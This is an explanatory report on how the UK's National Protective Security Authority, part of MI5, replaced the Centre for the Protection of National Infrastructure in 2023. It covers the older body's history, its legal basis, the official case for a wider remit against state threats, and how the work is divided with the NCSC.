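# How the UK's National Protective Security Authority replaced the CPNI in 2023

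## What was the CPNI, and how was it tied to MI5?

On 13 March 2023 the British government launched the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of the domestic security service MI5 that advises organisations on protecting their people and premises. The NPSA took over the responsibilities of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). Its remit extends beyond infrastructure to technology start-ups, events venues and universities, according to the Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023).

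By 2023, the CPNI had spent sixteen years advising the organisations that keep electricity, water, food and transport running. Its staff told them how to keep out terrorists, spies and disloyal employees. The organisations decided whether to act on the advice.

### Basic terms

Protective security means measures that make a target harder to attack, steal from or infiltrate, and it is separate from investigating the attacker. MI5 officers who follow a man planning to drive a truck into a railway station are investigating. Steel bollards in front of the entrance are protective security, and they also stop drivers nobody is following.

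The bollards are an example of physical security, which covers buildings, sites and equipment. Personnel security protects against harm done through people, such as staff whom an outsider has recruited or deceived, or who have turned against their employer. Security professionals call this danger the "insider threat". A water company practises personnel security when it checks an engineer's identity documents before issuing a pass to the control room.

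In the CPNI's early years, the national infrastructure had nine sectors: energy, food, water, transport, communications, government, emergency services, health and finance. Critical national infrastructure (CNI) included only the parts whose loss would badly damage the supply of essential services, according to the *2007–2008 Annual Report* of the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary body that oversees MI5 and the other intelligence agencies. For example, a power station that supplies a whole region might qualify, but the same company's billing office would not.

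In December 2006, before the CPNI existed, officials listed ten sectors of national infrastructure, including "public safety", and asked whether a loss could cause large-scale deaths, serious economic damage, other grave social consequences, or immediate concern to the government. When the CPNI opened, they dropped public safety and tied the definition to essential services. In *What's in a Name?* (2007), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Neil Ellis argued that this was more than a change of wording because it brought infrastructure security into line with the government's wider planning for emergencies. He also noted that national landmarks did not fit the new definition, whatever their loss might do to public morale. By the same logic, a university laboratory would not fit either, however much a foreign government wanted its research.

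A national technical authority is the body that government designates as its source of expert advice in one field of security. The Government Security Function's *Introducing government security* lists the three that existed before 2023: the CPNI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK National Authority for Counter Eavesdropping (UK NACE). A department would ask the CPNI how long a door would hold against an intruder, and would go to UK NACE if it feared there was a hidden microphone in a meeting room.

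### Two predecessors and a merger

The CPNI was formed from two organisations, only one of which belonged to MI5. The other was the National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC, pronounced "nicey"), which the government founded in 1999 to reduce the risk of electronic attack. *Reluctant hero*, Ron Condon's profile of NISCC for a computer security magazine around 2005, describes it as having more than 60 staff and a budget for buying in research. According to Condon, the people who ran it came from the military and the intelligence services, and were so uneasy with publicity that they told almost nobody about the website they launched for the general public.

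NISCC's director, Roger Cumming, told Condon that no single organisation could protect something as amorphous as the CNI, so NISCC drew experts from the intelligence services, defence and law enforcement as it needed them. About 85 per cent of the CNI was privately owned, so much of the work was talking to companies. Specialist teams wrote joint reports of 30 to 40 pages with firms in water, telecommunications or finance, describing how the firms' systems worked and where they were weak. NISCC also hosted "information exchanges", closed groups in which competitors told one another about security problems in confidence. It supplied the room and the secretary, and the members ran the meetings.

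MI5 contributed the National Security Advice Centre (NSAC), which advised on physical and personnel security. A company worried about both its perimeter fence and its computer network therefore had two sets of government advisers. The government merged the two into the CPNI, which began operating on 1 February 2007. MI5's Director General told the Intelligence and Security Committee that customers now had a single point of contact for protective security advice.

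### What the CPNI did

The fullest account of the CPNI's early work comes from Liz Siberry, then its director, in RUSI's *Protective Security* (2009). Siberry wrote that total protection is impossible, so much of the work went into trying to establish what mattered most. With the government departments responsible for each sector, CPNI staff built a scale that graded assets by the likely impact of their loss on essential services. They used it to compile a new catalogue of critical assets, and a mapping tool showed where these were and how their sites were laid out.

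The CPNI based its advice on research. It commissioned contractors to crash large trucks into barriers, and its wider programme covered blast, ballistics and the detection of explosives, weapons and chemical, biological and radiological materials. It also published guides to assessing the risk from insiders and to managing staff after they had been hired, since a loyal recruit might not stay loyal. Siberry thought organisations had sometimes neglected personnel security because the need for it was less obvious. The CPNI also sent warnings about computer attacks to IT security managers and continued the information exchanges.

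Some sectors, such as food with its many thousands of businesses, were far too large for the CPNI to visit every business in person. It served these sectors through published standards, including one on screening mail and another on protecting food from deliberate contamination, and through a register of competent security engineers that it launched with the Institution of Civil Engineers in 2009. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Security Policy Framework* also told government departments to consult CPNI guidance when they shaped their own security arrangements.

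The CPNI could advise companies on security but could not compel them to act. Owners and operators remained responsible for putting measures in place, and in 2009 Siberry described an unresolved debate over who should pay for them and whether regulation was necessary.

The NPSA (2023) wrote that the CPNI had focused "primarily on counter terrorism (CT) threats" to the CNI since 2007. The timing largely explains this focus. The CPNI opened less than two years after the London bombings of July 2005, and attackers struck London and Glasgow within five months of its opening. Its work also contributed to CONTEST, the government's counter-terrorism strategy, in which "Protect" was one of four strands.

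MI5 as a whole also concentrated on terrorism. In 2006/07 it gave 63 per cent of its resources to international terrorism, 17 per cent to terrorism related to Ireland and 3.5 per cent to counter-espionage, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee. Protective security received 10 per cent of MI5's effort that year, down from 14 per cent the year before. The committee pointed out that MI5 had still spent more on it, because the overall budget had risen. The increase must have been small, since MI5's spending grew by almost 41 per cent, and 10 per cent of the larger total is about the same sum as 14 per cent of the smaller one. Demand for protective security advice was growing at the same time.

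The CPNI's work always extended beyond counter-terrorism and infrastructure. The Intelligence and Security Committee recorded that by 2008 it was already advising chemical, aerospace and pharmaceutical companies that fell outside the critical national infrastructure. Siberry warned a year later that several countries were trying to obtain British commercial information to benefit their own programmes. In March 2021 the CPNI was publicising guidance for businesses on weighing security alongside their international strategy. Officials who later argued for a wider remit were asking to expand work that the CPNI had done on a modest scale from the beginning.

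### The cyber work moves to GCHQ

In 2016 the CPNI lost responsibility for cyber security, one of the three kinds of security that the merger had brought together. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records Chris Evans, a member of Parliament, counting twelve government bodies with a role in cyber security and asking officials which one a business should call. Paddy McGuinness, the deputy national security adviser, replied that most of the twelve existed mainly to serve government, and that the new NCSC brought the main cyber teams together in a different configuration.

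The NCSC had opened six weeks before that hearing, on 1 October 2016, as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It combined the cyber capabilities of four bodies listed in the UK Government's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2016* (2016): the CPNI, GCHQ's information security arm CESG, the national computer emergency response team CERT-UK and the Centre for Cyber Assessment. The change was meant to simplify matters. In the UK Government's *Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016), a prospectus issued that May, ministers promised a "single point of contact" for the public and private sectors.

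MI5's Director General had described the CPNI in almost the same words eight years earlier. The 2007 merger gave infrastructure companies one organisation to go to for all their protective security. After the 2016 merger, they had one for cyber security and another for everything else. The CPNI kept physical and personnel security, the two fields that NSAC had covered inside MI5 before 2007, while the work inherited from NISCC now belonged to GCHQ.

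### The legal basis

The CPNI had no statute of its own. It answered to the Director General of MI5 and operated under the Security Service Act 1989, according to The National Archives' catalogue. UK Parliament's *Security Service Act 1989* (1989) put MI5 on a legal footing for the first time, but it does not mention infrastructure, protective security or advice to companies. The authority for such advice has to come from the general functions the Act gives to MI5.

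Section 1(2) is the main source. It defines MI5's function as "the protection of national security", in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage and the activities of foreign agents. Protection is broader than investigation, and easily covers advice on bollards or staff vetting. The government read it that way before the CPNI existed. *National Intelligence Machinery*, a Cabinet Office booklet from about 2006, lists advising "government and others" on threats and suitable protective measures as one of four things MI5 does to fulfil its statutory functions.

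Section 1(3) also requires MI5 to safeguard the country's economic well-being, but only against threats from the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands. If a foreign government tried to copy a drug company's manufacturing process, advice on preventing the theft could rest on this subsection, and probably on the reference to espionage in section 1(2) as well. Section 1(3) would not apply if the thief were a rival firm in Manchester acting for itself.

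Neither subsection is limited to infrastructure. MI5 could therefore legally advise a pharmaceutical company or a university long before 2023, and the CPNI's focus on the CNI was a policy choice. The NPSA's wider remit required no change to the Act, which, as of May 2024, had last been amended in December 2018.

Two further provisions limited what the CPNI could tell the organisations it advised. Under section 2(2), the Director General must ensure that MI5 discloses information only as far as necessary for its functions or for certain purposes connected with crime and criminal proceedings. A warning to a company about a particular threat has to meet that test. Section 2(3) bars MI5 from passing on information for use in deciding whether to hire or keep someone, except under provisions that the Secretary of State has approved. An employer in the CNI could therefore learn from the CPNI how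 to screen applicants, but could not simply ask it what MI5 knew about one of them.

### A unit of MI5 or an interdepartmental body?

The CPNI was accountable to MI5's Director General, who under the Act controls MI5's operations and reports every year to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State. MI5's *Law and Governance* explains that MI5 works under the authority of a Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary.

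The best official description from the CPNI's early years suggests that it was not a unit of MI5. The Intelligence and Security Committee called it an "inter-departmental centre" to which MI5 was "a major contributor", which would be an odd way to describe a parent organisation and its own department. The published report blanks out the footnote to the second phrase, so the size of MI5's contribution remains secret. Siberry also described a mixed staff of sector specialists, subject specialists and security professionals, some of them on secondment from industry.

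The arrangement had a precedent in the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets the threat level for international terrorism. Since 2003 the centre had drawn its staff from the three intelligence agencies, the police and several departments. According to the UK Government's booklet, their home organisations kept paying them, while the head of the centre answered to MI5's Director General. The CPNI in its first years seems to have been the same type of body, interdepartmental and accountable to the head of MI5.

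That description may not fit the CPNI's last years. It dates from before 2016, when the CPNI still did the cyber work it had inherited from NISCC, its interdepartmental predecessor. After that work moved to GCHQ, the CPNI's remaining work was close to that of the old NSAC, which had always been part of MI5. The CPNI may therefore have become part of MI5 in practice well before March 2023, when the government publicly gave its successor that status.

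## Why did officials say the CPNI's remit was too narrow?

On 6 July 2022 Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, argued that protective security advice had to reach far more of the country than its infrastructure. He was speaking about China to an audience from business and universities at MI5's headquarters, alongside FBI director Chris Wray. It was the first time the heads of the two agencies had shared a public platform. McCallum's speech, which MI5 (2022) published the same day, contains most of the case for what became the NPSA.

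### The argument

McCallum told his audience that most of what was at risk from China was "not, so to speak, my stuff. It's yours." He quoted an early remark by President Xi Jinping that China "must research asymmetrical steps to catch up and overtake" in core technologies where it could not otherwise match the West by 2050. McCallum concluded that anyone working in "cutting-edge tech, AI, advanced research or product development" probably had know-how that interested the Chinese Communist Party. He mentioned AI only once more, as one of the technologies that ministers were encountering when they examined foreign investments.

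He then described how the know-how was leaving, in some cases through ordinary espionage. In late 2021 an American court convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets from the aviation industry. Xu's network had also pursued people in Britain. Other officers posed as a company to approach a British aviation expert online, entertained him on two trips to China and paid him for technical details of military aircraft. Hackers attacked government and commercial targets.

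Other routes needed little or no spying. More than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left Britain after the government tightened the scheme that vets foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. Smith's Harlow, a precision engineering firm, had handed over technology under a contract. "Clandestine espionage methodology isn't always necessary", McCallum said. This is awkward for a security service, whose investigators may find no crime in a signed contract or a research post.

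MI5 was already running seven times as many investigations as in 2018, and McCallum planned to "grow as much again". But he ruled out making the investigating agencies large enough to deal with all of this activity, which he said would be unaffordable and "wildly disproportionate" in a country whose agencies exist to protect democratic freedoms. Britain had almost 150,000 Chinese students, and he thought that in almost all cases their presence was good for both countries. Agencies that tried to watch every laboratory and start-up with a Chinese partner would spend most of their time on lawful relationships.

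The remaining option was to make the UK "a harder target". That was the CPNI's job, but critical national infrastructure was now "only one part of the picture". The CPNI's work also included wider advice campaigns such as Trusted Research and Secure Innovation. In May 2022 it had released an app, Think Before You Link, to help people recognise deceptive approaches on professional networking sites. Within about two months, reports from users had given investigators more than 100 new intelligence leads.

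McCallum assumed that expanding advice is cheaper than expanding investigation. That is probably true for the government, which can write one guide for thousands of companies. But the companies have to pay for the locks, staff checks and lawyers, and they may lose a deal, so hardening targets moves part of the cost of national security from the state to the organisations it advises.

### From a hint to a timetable

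In the July speech, McCallum said the CPNI aimed to reach ten times more organisations, but he gave no starting figure or date. As the CPNI grew, he added, "it'll probably need a new name. More on that another day."

McCallum was more definite on 16 November, in a speech MI5 published as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). He said the CPNI had to advise more kinds of organisation about more kinds of danger. Its way of working and its name would have to change, which he expected to happen in the first half of 2023.

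In his November speech, McCallum went beyond China and described Russian and Iranian examples of "state threats", the term officials use for hostile acts by or for foreign governments that stop short of war. Since January, MI5 had seen at least ten potential Iranian threats to kidnap or kill people in Britain. European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials during the year, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. McCallum called the expulsions the most significant strategic blow to Russian intelligence in recent European history. Governments can use such expulsions against spies with diplomatic posts, but not against investors or research partners without them.

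### Terrorism and "security through resilience"

Terrorism remained part of the case for a wider remit. MI5 and the police had disrupted 37 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2017, eight of them in the previous year. Much of their caseload involved people who had radicalised themselves and planned simple attacks. Such attackers often tell nobody their plans and can move quickly from idea to violence, and McCallum accepted that MI5 would not find and stop them all.

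He did not connect this to the CPNI's remit, but it is relevant because someone acting alone can choose a target that has nothing to do with essential services, such as a concert or a market. Wider advice was needed against state threats because the targets were so numerous and some of the routes were lawful, and against lone attackers because the police may have no warning.

In March 2023 ministers made this reasoning general policy in the UK Government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (IR2023), which updated the 2021 security and foreign policy strategy. It introduced a "new operating model for national security", under which most government effort would go into "protective and preparatory action". Ministers called this "security through resilience". It would let operational teams concentrate on long-term work, such as breaking up criminal networks overseas. Ministers also expected the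 policy to strengthen "deterrence by denial", which means discouraging attackers by making them expect to fail.

Resilience in this sense covers much more than protective security, and the same chapter deals with energy supply, health, the economy and the border. The NPSA's role was to provide expertise and connect government with business on economic security. Ministers warned that the model would take time to build, as the counter-terrorism system had after 2001.

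### What the figures and cases can support

McCallum said his examples came from "a far larger set", which outsiders cannot inspect. He chose them to persuade, and the evidence for them varies in strength. Courts convicted Xu and an Estonian scientist who had passed information to Chinese handlers, so the evidence in those cases has been tested publicly. The British aviation expert is anonymous, and only MI5 has given an account of what happened to him. Several cases took place abroad, and Smith's Harlow was the only British company McCallum named as a victim.

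LBC's *MI5 warns of sharp rise in foreign states trying to steal secrets* specifies that the sevenfold increase was in investigations into Chinese activity. This figure measures MI5's work, so it depends on how many investigators MI5 has and what it tells them to look for. McCallum called the earlier effort against China "previously-constrained", so the count began from a low base. He also said that this effort had "more than doubled", which is much less than a sevenfold increase. Unless the effort grew much more than that phrase implies, the average investigation in 2022 received fewer resources than the average one in 2018.

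None of this shows how much British organisations had lost. McCallum repeated a description of the problem as "the biggest wealth transfer in human history" but gave no estimate for Britain. The only sum he mentioned in the speech was £3m, which a Chinese company paid to a British one.

City A.M.'s *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* reported more figures that he gave at Stanford University in 2023. Suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, and more than 20 Chinese firms had considered or attempted to gain access to sensitive technology through investment. These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed, but they support the claim about capacity, since MI5 could hardly investigate 20,000 approaches one by one.

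The day after the July speech, China's embassy in London called the allegations "completely groundless" and the cases "pure shadow chasing", in a statement China Daily published as *Embassy spokesperson's remarks on the wrong comments related to China* (2022). The embassy accused the British and American agencies of eavesdropping, theft and subversion of their own, and likened them to a thief crying "catch thief". Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, used nearly the same words in Beijing, according to the Washington Examiner's *China denies FBI and MI5 allegations of espionage and intellectual property theft*. DW's *FBI, MI5 warn business leaders about Chinese espionage* (2022) reported that he also called the United States the biggest threat to world peace. The embassy did not discuss any individual case, including Xu's conviction, so its denial does little to counter the evidence.

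### Smith's Harlow

In McCallum's account, Smith's Harlow agreed in 2017 to make three transfers of technology to a Chinese firm, Futures Aerospace. For the first, Futures paid £3m and received quality control procedures and training courses. Smith's Harlow then shared more of its valuable intellectual property, and Futures abandoned the deal. In 2020 Smith's Harlow went into administration, in which insolvency specialists take control of a failing company. The British firm's chairman said that Futures had taken what it wanted and "didn't need the shell of Smith's".

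The NPSA and the NCSC give a fuller version in *Secure Innovation* (2023), their booklet for technology start-ups. The case study doesn't name the company in its text but cites a January 2020 article in *The Times* about Smith's Harlow. According to the booklet, the company had accepted a takeover offer under which the buyer paid a share of the agreed price for each technology transfer. Two years later the buyer had still not completed the purchase, and said it was struggling to get approval from its own government. Meanwhile, the British company had lost its licence to make military equipment for western powers because of its links with the buyer.

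McCallum did not mention the licence, which matters because a manufacturer that can no longer sell to western armed forces may fail even if nobody copies its methods. It may also fail because its owners had counted on a sale that never happened. Companies House's *Company Overview for SMITH'S (HARLOW) LIMITED (00549932)* confirms that administration began on 3 February 2020 but gives no cause. McCallum described a sequence of events and left the audience to infer the cause, whereas LBC later wrote that the firm "was forced into administration" after the deal.

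A second company, Harlow Engineering Limited, trading as "Smiths Harlow", later entered administration on 2 March 2022, according to The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2022). Its address has the same road and postcode as the first company's in The Gazette's *Notices to Creditors* (2021), but how the two were related is unclear. The second failure might be a late effect of the lost licence and technology, or the business might have had other weaknesses. McCallum listed the case among the ways the Communist Party extracts advantage from Britain, but neither he nor the NPSA offered evidence that the Chinese state had directed Futures.

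### What could advice have changed?

Smith's Harlow chose to sell, so advice on the deal might have helped where better locks and staff vetting would not. NPSA tells founders to investigate prospective investors, decide what to share and when, and write protections for their technology into contracts. A company following that advice could have withheld its most valuable methods until the buyer had paid in full. The booklet also warns that an early choice of partner may affect who is willing to do business later, which is close to what happened with the military licence.

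The owners might have ignored all of it. The buyer was paying for the technology in instalments, and a company that needed the £3m could not easily have refused to hand anything over. NPSA's *The Threat* gives investors another example of companies knowingly agreeing to transfer technology. In 2004 China invited bids to build 200 high-speed trains, on terms that required foreign manufacturers to transfer key technologies to a Chinese partner. Four manufacturers formed joint ventures, presumably because they judged the contract worth the risk. Chinese firms later allegedly broke a promise to use the technology only in China.

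Ministers can block a sale that the owner wants to make, a power advisers lack. In December 2019, weeks before Smith's Harlow went into administration, the business secretary intervened on national security grounds in a Chinese-backed fund's purchase of Mettis Aerospace, another British manufacturer. Machinery Market's *Mettis Aerospace acquisition called off* (2020) reported the end of that deal the following March. In July 2022, the month of McCallum's speech, the government used a national security law to block the University of Manchester from licensing robot vision technology to a Beijing company, according to Silicon UK's *UK Blocks China Licensing Sensor Tech From Manchester University*. The case of Smith's Harlow, the one British company McCallum named, therefore supports legal powers over deals more than it supports a larger advisory body, although an adviser could at least have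 warned the owners of the danger.

The case for advice is stronger where someone has deceived the target. The aviation expert might have refused the trips to China if he had known who was paying. In a more recent example, MI5 warned universities on 30 September 2026 that the China General Technology Research Institute was funding research for China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. More than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on the institute's projects, according to *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026), whose title quotes China's rejection of the alert. The fields included AI and hiding data in online pictures, according to China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026). MI5 accepted that many of those involved had acted in good faith, because the institute had obscured its connection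 to the ministry.

Those academics could have followed general guidance on checking a funder's background and still found nothing. They needed the name of the institute, which MI5 had to discover first. Advice to universities and companies can therefore save investigators some work, but advice about a well-disguised funder depends on what investigators find.

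## What changed in March 2023, and what does the NPSA leave to the NCSC?

Ministers launched the NPSA with IR2023 on 13 March 2023, eight months after McCallum hinted that the CPNI would need a new name. They presented it largely as an economic measure. IR2023 placed the NPSA under the government's promise to give businesses more clarity about its approach to economic security, so that Britain would remain "a great place to invest".

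### The announcement

Tom Tugendhat, the security minister, said science, technology and academia were "as much on the front lines of national security" as critical infrastructure. According to the Home Office, he added that hostile actors were trying to steal intellectual property from British institutions. The NPSA would help businesses and universities protect themselves and keep their competitive advantage.

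Officials did not describe the new audience consistently. In IR2023, ministers referred to "sensitive sectors of the economy" and gave critical infrastructure, emerging technology and academia as examples. The Home Office listed start-ups, events venues and universities, but also "businesses" in general. The NPSA named science and technology, public places, research and academia, and the national infrastructure. A furniture maker is a business but hardly belongs to a sensitive sector, so whether the NPSA was meant to serve it depends on the description. The CPNI had a definition of critical national infrastructure to work from, but officials offered no similar test for the NPSA's wider remit.

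The NPSA's wider audience also included people who knew less about security. In the 2009 RUSI article, Siberry had described guides for security managers and personnel departments, with further material on a restricted website. The NPSA continued to advise specialists, but promised guidance that people with little or no security expertise could also understand. In a launch video, McCallum said the threats now affected many people who might have to think about national security "for the first time". A start-up founder, for example, may only need to know that a friendly stranger offering consultancy work could be a spy, while an engineer designing a blast-resistant window needs test data.

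### Ten times more customers

Ministers gave the NPSA "a target to reach ten times more customers by 2025", which it would pursue through better digital services and public campaigns. The NPSA called the same figure an "ambition" and measured it against its customer numbers "today". The Home Office gave no figure in its announcement and promised only "many more organisations".

This wording would make the result hard to check. McCallum had spoken of organisations in July 2022, but "customers" could also include individuals who download an app. "Reach" could mean a visit from an adviser or a glance at an advertisement, which a campaign can show to many people. Officials also didn't publish the number of customers the CPNI had in March 2023, so outsiders could not tell how many the NPSA needed for a tenfold increase. The deadline was unclear too, since "by 2025" could mean the beginning of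 that year or the end.

### Before and after

| | CPNI, in its last years | NPSA, from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Accountable to the head of MI5 | Part of MI5 |
| Technical role | National technical authority for physical and personnel security | The same |
| Main threats | Mainly terrorism, with growing work on state threats | Terrorism and state threats |
| Audience | Mainly infrastructure operators and security professionals | Infrastructure, technology companies, universities, public venues and other businesses, including non-specialists |
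| Means of delivery | Specialist advisers, standards and guides, later also public campaigns | Mainly campaigns and online guidance, with some advice in person |
| Cyber work | None of its own after 2016; the NCSC led | The NCSC leads, with some joint guidance |

The clearest continuity is in the technical role. *National surveillance camera strategy and the critical national infrastructure* (2017), written by officials working on surveillance cameras, describes the CPNI as the government authority for physical and personnel security advice to the national infrastructure. The NPSA covers the same two subjects, but its name no longer limits it to infrastructure.

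The NPSA now covers a broad range of threats. The front page of its website, *National Protective Security Authority*, offers guidance on drones, sabotage, insiders, explosives, arson, intellectual property and "democratic interference", among other subjects. Several of these would have suited the CPNI, but democratic interference has little to do with protecting infrastructure such as the water supply.

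### Was it a new body?

The Home Office announced that the government had created "a new body". The NPSA wrote that the CPNI had "evolved", and used "we" for both organisations when it described the work done since 2007. ProtectUK, the counter-terrorism police's advice website, used both descriptions in a single notice, which is titled *The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) has evolved* (2023) but announces a new body in its first sentence.

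The government's website lists the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure as closed on 13 March 2023 and gives the reason as "replaced". Renaming an organisation on the site requires closing one entry and opening another, so the listing shows little about whether the staff, budget or work changed that day.

The evidence for continuity is stronger. Besides the CPNI's technical role, the NPSA inherited four campaigns that the Home Office described as successful and already running:

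- Trusted Research helps universities and researchers judge the risks of working with foreign partners.
- Secure Innovation advises technology start-ups and their investors.
- Protected Procurement deals with risks that come through suppliers.
- Think Before You Link warns people about false profiles on professional networking sites.

*New Authority established to provide protective Security Advice*, published by the Security Institute, a professional association, told members that the CPNI had "increasingly needed" to work with emerging technology and academia, so the work had changed before the name did. The NPSA was an existing organisation with a new name, a public mandate for work it had already begun and a much larger target audience. Calling it a "new body" probably suited ministers who had a strategy to launch, while "evolved" would have reassured the power companies and airports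 that had relied on the CPNI for years.

The Secure Innovation booklet rewrites the older advice for beginners. The NPSA tells founders to make one board member responsible for security and to identify the assets the company could not survive losing. They should then put barriers around those assets and limit who can get past them. As the company grows, it should screen recruits according to the risks of each role and plan for someone eventually breaching its defences. Siberry's staff had given infrastructure companies much the same advice about critical assets and insiders in 2009. The booklet is shorter and friendlier, and is written for readers who have no security department.

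### "Accountable to" MI5 or "part of" it?

The official description of the link to MI5 changed. The trade publication IFSEC Global described the CPNI as "accountable to" MI5's Director General, whereas the NPSA calls itself part of MI5. MI5 calls the NPSA "our protective security arm" in the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025*, which officials wrote for colleagues across government.

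The CPNI's replacement by the NPSA in March 2023 almost certainly did not alter anyone's legal status. The NPSA, like the CPNI, has no statute of its own and relies on MI5's functions under the Security Service Act 1989.

The organisation itself may have changed as well as its description, but little is public. The government website's entry for the CPNI names two parent bodies, MI5 and GCHQ. GCHQ's inclusion is odd because the CPNI had given up its cyber work in 2016. GCHQ may have kept contributing staff or money, or perhaps nobody corrected the entry. The NPSA's entry, *National Protective Security Authority*, mentions only MI5. Officials may therefore have ended a shared arrangement in March 2023, or ended it years earlier and updated the description at the launch.

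The description still matters to the people receiving the advice, because a founder who deals with the NPSA knows that the adviser belongs to MI5. Some founders will take the advice more seriously for that reason, and others may hesitate to discuss their foreign investors with an intelligence service.

### Who advises on what

The British government divides its own security into four fields, covered by three national technical authorities. The NPSA is responsible for physical and personnel security, the NCSC for cyber security, and UK NACE for technical security, which mainly means protection against hidden microphones, cameras and similar devices.

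The NPSA's launch did not change the division of responsibilities with the NCSC, which had been in place since 2016. The Record's *UK launches new agency to tackle state-sponsored threats to business* (2023) reported MI5's acknowledgement that the NCSC would remain the lead authority on cyber security. The CPNI had long referred cyber security questions to the NCSC. Its *Cyber Security* page directed readers there and explained that the NCSC's website now held the guidance the two had published together.

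NaCTSO does not fit this scheme, because it deals with a particular threat, terrorism, and advises on some of the same barriers and searches as the NPSA. The two differ more in how they work than in what they advise on. The NPSA contributes research, technical standards and MI5's knowledge of the threat. NaCTSO is a police unit that reaches venues and other crowded places through police forces, so the manager of a concert hall is more likely to meet a police adviser than anyone from MI5.

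The three technical authorities divide their work by the method of attack. A foreign intelligence service may try to steal the same design by email, through an employee and with a microphone, so the target may have to work out how the theft is happening before it knows which authority to ask for help.

### An illustrative case

A hypothetical company of twelve people trains AI models to design battery materials and rents a floor in a shared office. One spring, an unidentified recruiter offers an engineer well-paid consultancy work online. The finance manager receives an email with a link to a false payroll site. An unvetted guest arrives with a prospective investor and disappears for ten minutes during the tour. A week later, a competitor mentions a plan the founders have discussed only in their meeting room.

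The NPSA is responsible for the threat from the recruiter, because the engineer could give something away even if every computer is secure. The engineer could use the NPSA's Think Before You Link app to look for signs that the recruiter's profile is false. The Secure Innovation booklet describes an employee of an American agrochemical company who allegedly spent two years in contact with Chinese officials about possible jobs, and hinted in interviews that he could reproduce his employer's technology. He then resigned, copied files to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Law enforcement officers stopped him before he boarded.

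The finance manager should turn to the NCSC about the email, since it helps businesses, the public sector and individuals. *How to spot a scam email, text message or call* explains how to recognise a fraudulent message and check whether a suspicious one is genuine.

A visitor wandering around the office is a matter for the NPSA, which recommends a firm process for admitting visitors, escorts where necessary, and separate zones for sensitive work. Its guidance on searching people concentrates on weapons and explosives, but it advises that the same principles can help find recording devices, so some counter-terrorism expertise is also useful against spies. A tenant in a shared building may not control the front desk, so the founders would probably have to start controlling access at their own door.

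The suspected bug is the hardest of the four. UK NACE has the expertise, but it mainly serves government, the armed forces, the police and critical national infrastructure, according to *UK NACE* by FCDO Services, the Foreign Office agency that houses it. A young battery company is unlikely to be any of these. *What to do if you suspect your organisation is being targeted*, also by FCDO Services, gives general advice. The founders should stop sensitive conversations in the room but otherwise behave normally, so that the eavesdropper does not realise they are suspicious. They should leave any device they find alone.

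FCDO Services expects an organisation's own technical security staff to call in UK NACE, but a company of twelve has none. Someone who finds a device in "a private setting" should ring the police on 101, the non-emergency number, and the police will inform UK NACE. It is unclear whether a rented office counts as a private setting, but the founders have no better option. UK NACE seems to want a wider audience, because in a statement for Chartered Security Professionals, a register of qualified practitioners, it described a programme to engage industry and teach organisations about technical attacks.

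The founders might also be wrong to treat the four incidents as separate. The guest could have plugged a device into the office network, and the recruiter could have written the email. The NPSA and NCSC booklet Secure Innovation warns that a well-configured computer is still at risk in an unlocked room, and that a safe is pointless if nobody has checked the people who can open it. Its example is Tesla, where criminals reportedly tried in 2020 to bribe an employee to install malicious software inside a factory. Advice on passwords alone would not have covered the bribe, which was the most important part of the attack. The plan failed because the employee reported the approach.

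Electronic locks and security cameras also concern both authorities, because they are physical security products that run on software. A hacker might use one to open a door or enter a company's network. The NPSA and NCSC therefore wrote a joint scheme, Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems, to give buyers confidence in the digital parts of such products. They have also built an online tool that produces a security plan for a young technology company from its leaders' answers to simple questions. Founders can use it to get a first plan without knowing which authority covers which danger.

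### Advice and legal powers

Like the CPNI, the NPSA cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, since the 1989 Act gives MI5 no power to tell a company how to protect itself. MI5 also describes itself in the College for National Security's guide as "not an executive agency", and works with the police to secure convictions and disrupt threats. Founders who ignore the advice in the Secure Innovation booklet break no NPSA rule, so the NPSA appeals to their self-interest by telling them that good security can make a company more attractive to investors and customers.

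Under the National Security and Investment Act, ministers can block a deal, attach conditions or undo it after completion, and in 2022 they issued 14 final orders using these powers. The National Security Secretariat in the Cabinet Office screens the investments. In 2023 the law singled out 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. An investor who wanted more than a quarter of the battery company's shares would probably have to notify the government before completing the purchase. The NPSA could only advise the founders to check who the investor was.

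These powers let ministers order a company to sell what it has already bought, as happened with Britain's largest semiconductor factory. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company, bought Newport Wafer Fab for £63m, and the government at first let the purchase stand. In April 2022 Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee accused ministers of failing to take the national interest seriously. That November, ministers ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory because they feared the loss of technology and know-how. Nexperia rejected the security concerns and said it would appeal to protect more than 500 jobs. Advice could not have reversed the purchase, but mistaken advice does much less harm than a mistaken order, and the government had reached opposite conclusions about the same factory.

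Export controls work similarly. The Secure Innovation booklet tells companies to find out whether their products, software or technical knowledge need an export licence, but the Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, handles the applications. It refused licences on national security grounds 174 times in 2023.

Protection against terrorism is also becoming a legal duty for many venues. In IR2023, ministers promised a draft bill that would require the owners and operators of public places to protect visitors from attacks. Parliament passed the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act in 2025. It is known as Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, who died in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. The Act covers many public premises where at least 200 people may gather, and imposes heavier duties where at least 800 may. Ministers said they would allow at least two years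 before the duties took effect.

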